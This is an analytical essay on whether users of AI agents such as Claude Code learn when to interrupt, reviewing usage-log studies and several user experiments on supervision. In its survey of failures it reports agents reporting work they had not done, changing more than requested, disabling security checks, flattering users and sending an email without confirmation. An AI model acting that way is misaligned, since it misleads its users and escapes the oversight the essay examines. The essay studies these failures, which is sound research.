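The largest body of evidence on everyday users of AI agents comes from usage logs. These record when someone stepped in but not whether they should have, so they can't show how many errors a user missed, as a test with planted errors can. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code used such logs to examine how people's supervision changes with experience. The results are consistent with users learning to interrupt only when it matters, but other explanations also fit. Experiments and surveys help distinguish between these explanations, although most took each participant less than an hour.

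### From approving steps to interrupting

At the time, Claude Code required users to approve every file change and command by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

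Anthropic thinks that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in if something goes wrong. If Anthropic is right, people who stop approving each step keep watching, and some get better at judging when to step in.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even they let nine turns in ten run without interrupting. In a typical session, which later data from Anthropic put at about four turns, a new user would interrupt about once every five sessions and an experienced one about once every three.

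The agent helps decide when a person should step in. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than interruptions as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it asks partly in response to its own uncertainty, though Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

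Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have learned to give better instructions, but a better agent would produce both changes even if the staff had learned nothing.

The staff figures are also hard to compare with those for the public. At the public rate of 9% of turns, it would take about 37 turns to reach the staff average of 3.3 interruptions. Staff must therefore have much longer sessions or interrupt much more often, or their average must include other kinds of intervention.

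### Other explanations for the same figures

People interrupt more on complex tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt more of them. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty. Anthropic later estimated that the value of an average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, so people may also have been using the agent for more demanding work as they gained experience.

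The experienced users may also be a different kind of user from most newcomers. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged at least about five a day. Most newcomers probably never use a coding agent that much.

The average rate of automatic approval could rise with experience even if no user changed, because users who approve more may be more likely to keep using the agent. For example, if one newcomer in ten approves everything automatically in 45% of sessions and the rest do so in 17%, the average for newcomers is about 20%. If only the first group reaches 750 sessions, the average at that point is 45%. Anthropic can link a user's sessions over time, so it could check how people who reached 750 sessions had behaved in their first 50.

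Some evidence suggests that people differ this much from the start. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students do 16 small jobs in a web application, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group worked by hand, another could also ask an AI assistant to do the job, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

In the two groups with an assistant, differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used it. The type of job had no clear effect. Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update, so they did not seem to avoid delegating the most destructive jobs. Some students rarely used the assistant even though they were told to rely on it.

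The measure was crude, since a count of messages doesn't show how careful each request was. Deleting a made-up user in a test application also does no harm, so the students had little reason to be cautious. But the result makes it more plausible that Claude Code's heaviest users had always been keen to delegate. Delegating also doesn't necessarily save time. Students told to rely on the assistant clicked 5.7 times per job, compared with 10.0 for those working by hand, but they were not significantly faster.

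Interruptions probably rose partly because more users turned off approval prompts, which left them no way to stop an action except by interrupting. If people interrupted automatically approved sessions three times as often as other sessions, doubling the share of such sessions from 20% to 40% would raise the overall rate from 5% of turns to about 6.4%. To raise it to 9%, they would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and only 1% in the rest. The change in settings therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

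New users may also start with approval prompts only because that was the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a newer setting in which a program checks each action for danger, so users see fewer prompts. Auto mode has since become the default. If people who start with it interrupt about 9% of turns from their first week, the original rise had more to do with settings than with experience.

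Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. In the same study, it argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Such rules would also make its product less convenient. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the company discusses harder tasks and default settings as possible explanations. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis from the published averages. The study also covers only one company's product, used mostly for programming, where people can test the agent's work more easily than in law or medicine.

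### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

Experience with an agent is different from knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined task knowledge in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. A model read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she knows which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notices when it breaks one.

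A typical message from an expert led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Much of this 140% gap comes from differences in what they were doing. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point expertise scale came with about 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert.

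Users made about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change, leaving the rest to the agent. This gives users a reason to interrupt when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, even if they can't judge its code.

The clearest difference was in how sessions ended after something went wrong. "Verified success" in the table means a model judged that the user reached her goal and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. "Abandoned" means the session failed and produced no code.

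| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

These rates compare people doing similar work of similar value. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a user may need only a working knowledge of the subject to step in successfully when an agent runs into trouble. Knowing how to program seemed to matter less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time.

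However, the expertise ratings are partly circular. The model based them partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. A user who made a good correction therefore looked more expert, and her session was also more likely to succeed. A user might also seem less knowledgeable because the agent got stuck and she ran out of ideas. The study is reasonable evidence that knowledge of the task helps people recover from an agent's mistakes, but it overstates how much it helps if the ratings partly reflect the outcome.

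Anthropic reports how much the agent did per message but not how often users at each level of expertise interrupted, so it is unclear whether experts interrupt more. They might stop the agent sooner, or they might give clearer instructions and so have less need to stop it.

### An experiment with an agent that plans first

To find out whether stepping in helps, researchers have to assign people to do it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to supervise an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill or booking flights. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out.

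One group of participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. A second group could supervise the execution by approving each action, giving the agent feedback or replacing the action with their own. A third group could do both, and a fourth had to accept whatever the agent did. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Edits the plan | Supervises execution | Both |
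|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

None of the differences in the bottom row is statistically reliable. The results for individual tasks fit the break-even rule for overrides. In the three tasks where the agent did well alone, people made the results worse or left them about the same. People helped most when the agent usually failed and they could step in at the stage where it made the mistake. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent skipped one. Splitting the step fixed this, but people who supervised only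 the execution were too late to prevent it. In the travel task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so only people who supervised the execution could correct it.

Participants who supervised the execution of the travel task got a correct result less than a quarter of the time. People were generally willing to intervene, as 114 of the 124 who could change an action did so at least once, but they had difficulty recognising which action was wrong.

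He et al. found that being involved had no significant effect on how much people trusted the agent, or on how well their trust matched its results. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if participants trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Trust was calibrated about half the time in every group. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan.

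That measure counts trust in the flawed credit-card plan as wrong, but trusting it was sensible because it led to a correct payment 78% of the time without help. People who trusted the perfect trip plan are counted as right, even though the agent almost always failed to carry it out. A separate question about the finished execution avoids this problem. People's trust matched the result about 65% of the time, again with no clear difference between groups.

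The experiment also suggests that experience doesn't automatically make users better at judging when to trust an agent. People who reported more experience with automatic assistants trusted this agent more, but their trust matched its results slightly less well, with a correlation of −0.20. The correlation is weak and based on people's own reports, and general familiarity with assistants is not the same as hundreds of sessions with one agent.

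People who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. He and colleagues expected the study to take 30 minutes and paid people who did both kinds of supervision for an extra ten. With a third more time, the success rate was 56% instead of 54%.

The agent used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those people use now. A newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes in such simple tasks, so people would have less to fix and more correct plans they could spoil. The participants did only six tasks, so the experiment tests whether people can step in well at first, not whether they would learn to.

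### Failures that users don't see

People can learn from an agent's mistakes only if they notice them. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents. They used a language model to sort the posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't wanted. They grouped these failures into 23 types, such as ignoring an instruction, continuing to run without making progress, and reporting work the agent had not done.

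Seventy-three experienced users each read short scenarios showing five types of failure, one per scenario, and rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. The types they considered more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most serious failures.

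If these ratings are right, watching an agent and interrupting it works best against the least serious failures. Users can easily see that an agent is stuck in a loop, but they may not notice that it has disabled a security check. However, the ratings are opinions about imagined cases and don't measure what people catch. Participants may also have rated some failures as serious because they would be hard to notice, since an error that someone spots immediately has less time to do damage.

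Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than those who only thought it plausible. They also rated it 0.6 points less serious and were more willing to keep delegating. People may learn to spot failures they have seen before, but the difference in noticeability could also arise without any learning, because people who never noticed a failure would say they hadn't experienced it. The "experienced" group therefore includes only people who noticed at least one such failure, and who would consider it easier to notice.

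Memory is another obstacle. When Mittal and colleagues first asked participants to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example of such a failure. Later, 13 of the 16 participants who read about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Users can hardly match their trust closely to an agent's record if they have forgotten much of it.

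People's accounts of what they do after an agent fails suggest a different kind of learning. The most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions, at 36% of the proposed remedies. Others checked its work themselves or restricted what it could do without permission. One participant, who found that an agent had changed more than requested, discarded all its changes and redid the fix by hand. Since then, this person has stated the limits of each task and reviewed every change before accepting it, rather than trusting the agent's summary. Users like this may become better supervisors while interrupting less, because they prevent some failures beforehand and catch others afterwards.

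### Actions that leave no time to interrupt

Watching an agent doesn't help much if it does something irreversible before its user can react. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports this problem among 20 computer-science students who had little experience with agents. The students used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can send messages and change files. They gave it five tasks, including finding a payment deadline in a folder and emailing a professor.

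The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. On a five-point scale, students' trust averaged 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. How much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for a user's regret over an action she would not have authorised, even though the agent carried it out competently.

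The lower trust in the email task may partly reflect a worse result, since students also rated it the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 out of 5. It is also debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority, because the task was to draft and send an email. One student acknowledged having told it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a review.

The stakes alone don't explain the reaction. When the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, a mistake could have affected a grade, but trust averaged 3.80 and few students wanted it to ask first. They could check its answer before submitting anything, whereas the email had already reached someone else. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the study can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of another person seeing it.

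For irreversible actions, an approval prompt set up in advance is a better safeguard than watching the agent. This limits how far Anthropic's findings can support a general move from approval to watching. Most coding work can be undone, and the company estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. An approval prompt for just those actions would seldom interrupt users, and it would still appear when they weren't watching.

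### What usage logs can't show

There is fairly good evidence that experienced users supervise agents differently, but only weak evidence that they choose better moments to step in. An interruption rate can't show whether they do, because logs don't record which mistakes users missed. The invented figures below are for three users whose agents each go wrong in 100 of 1,000 turns.

| User | Turns interrupted | Of these, agent was going wrong | Of these, agent was doing fine | Failures missed |
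|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 50 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Experienced user who has learned | 90 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Experienced user who just interrupts more | 90 | 36 | 54 | 64 |

Both experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, and their logs would look the same, but one catches 70% of the failures and the other only 36%. The second is no better than the new user at telling good turns from bad, since 40% of interruptions are justified for both of them.

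The difference between an experienced user who had learned when to step in and one who hadn't would appear in the turns they didn't interrupt. If reviewers checked 500 of these turns from each user, they would find about 16 failures for the first and 35 for the second. They would also need to know how the interrupted turns would have turned out, which researchers could test by letting a copy of the agent finish the work in an isolated environment and checking the result.

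A study of whether users learn when to step in should follow the same people from their first sessions and give them tasks of similar difficulty. Otherwise, an apparent improvement could come from lighter users dropping out or from tasks getting harder. Some tasks should use an older version of the agent. If users catch more failures only with the newer version, which makes fewer mistakes, the agent has improved more than they have. Anthropic says that privacy rules prevent it from inspecting customers' sessions by hand, so it would need volunteers or could begin with its own staff.
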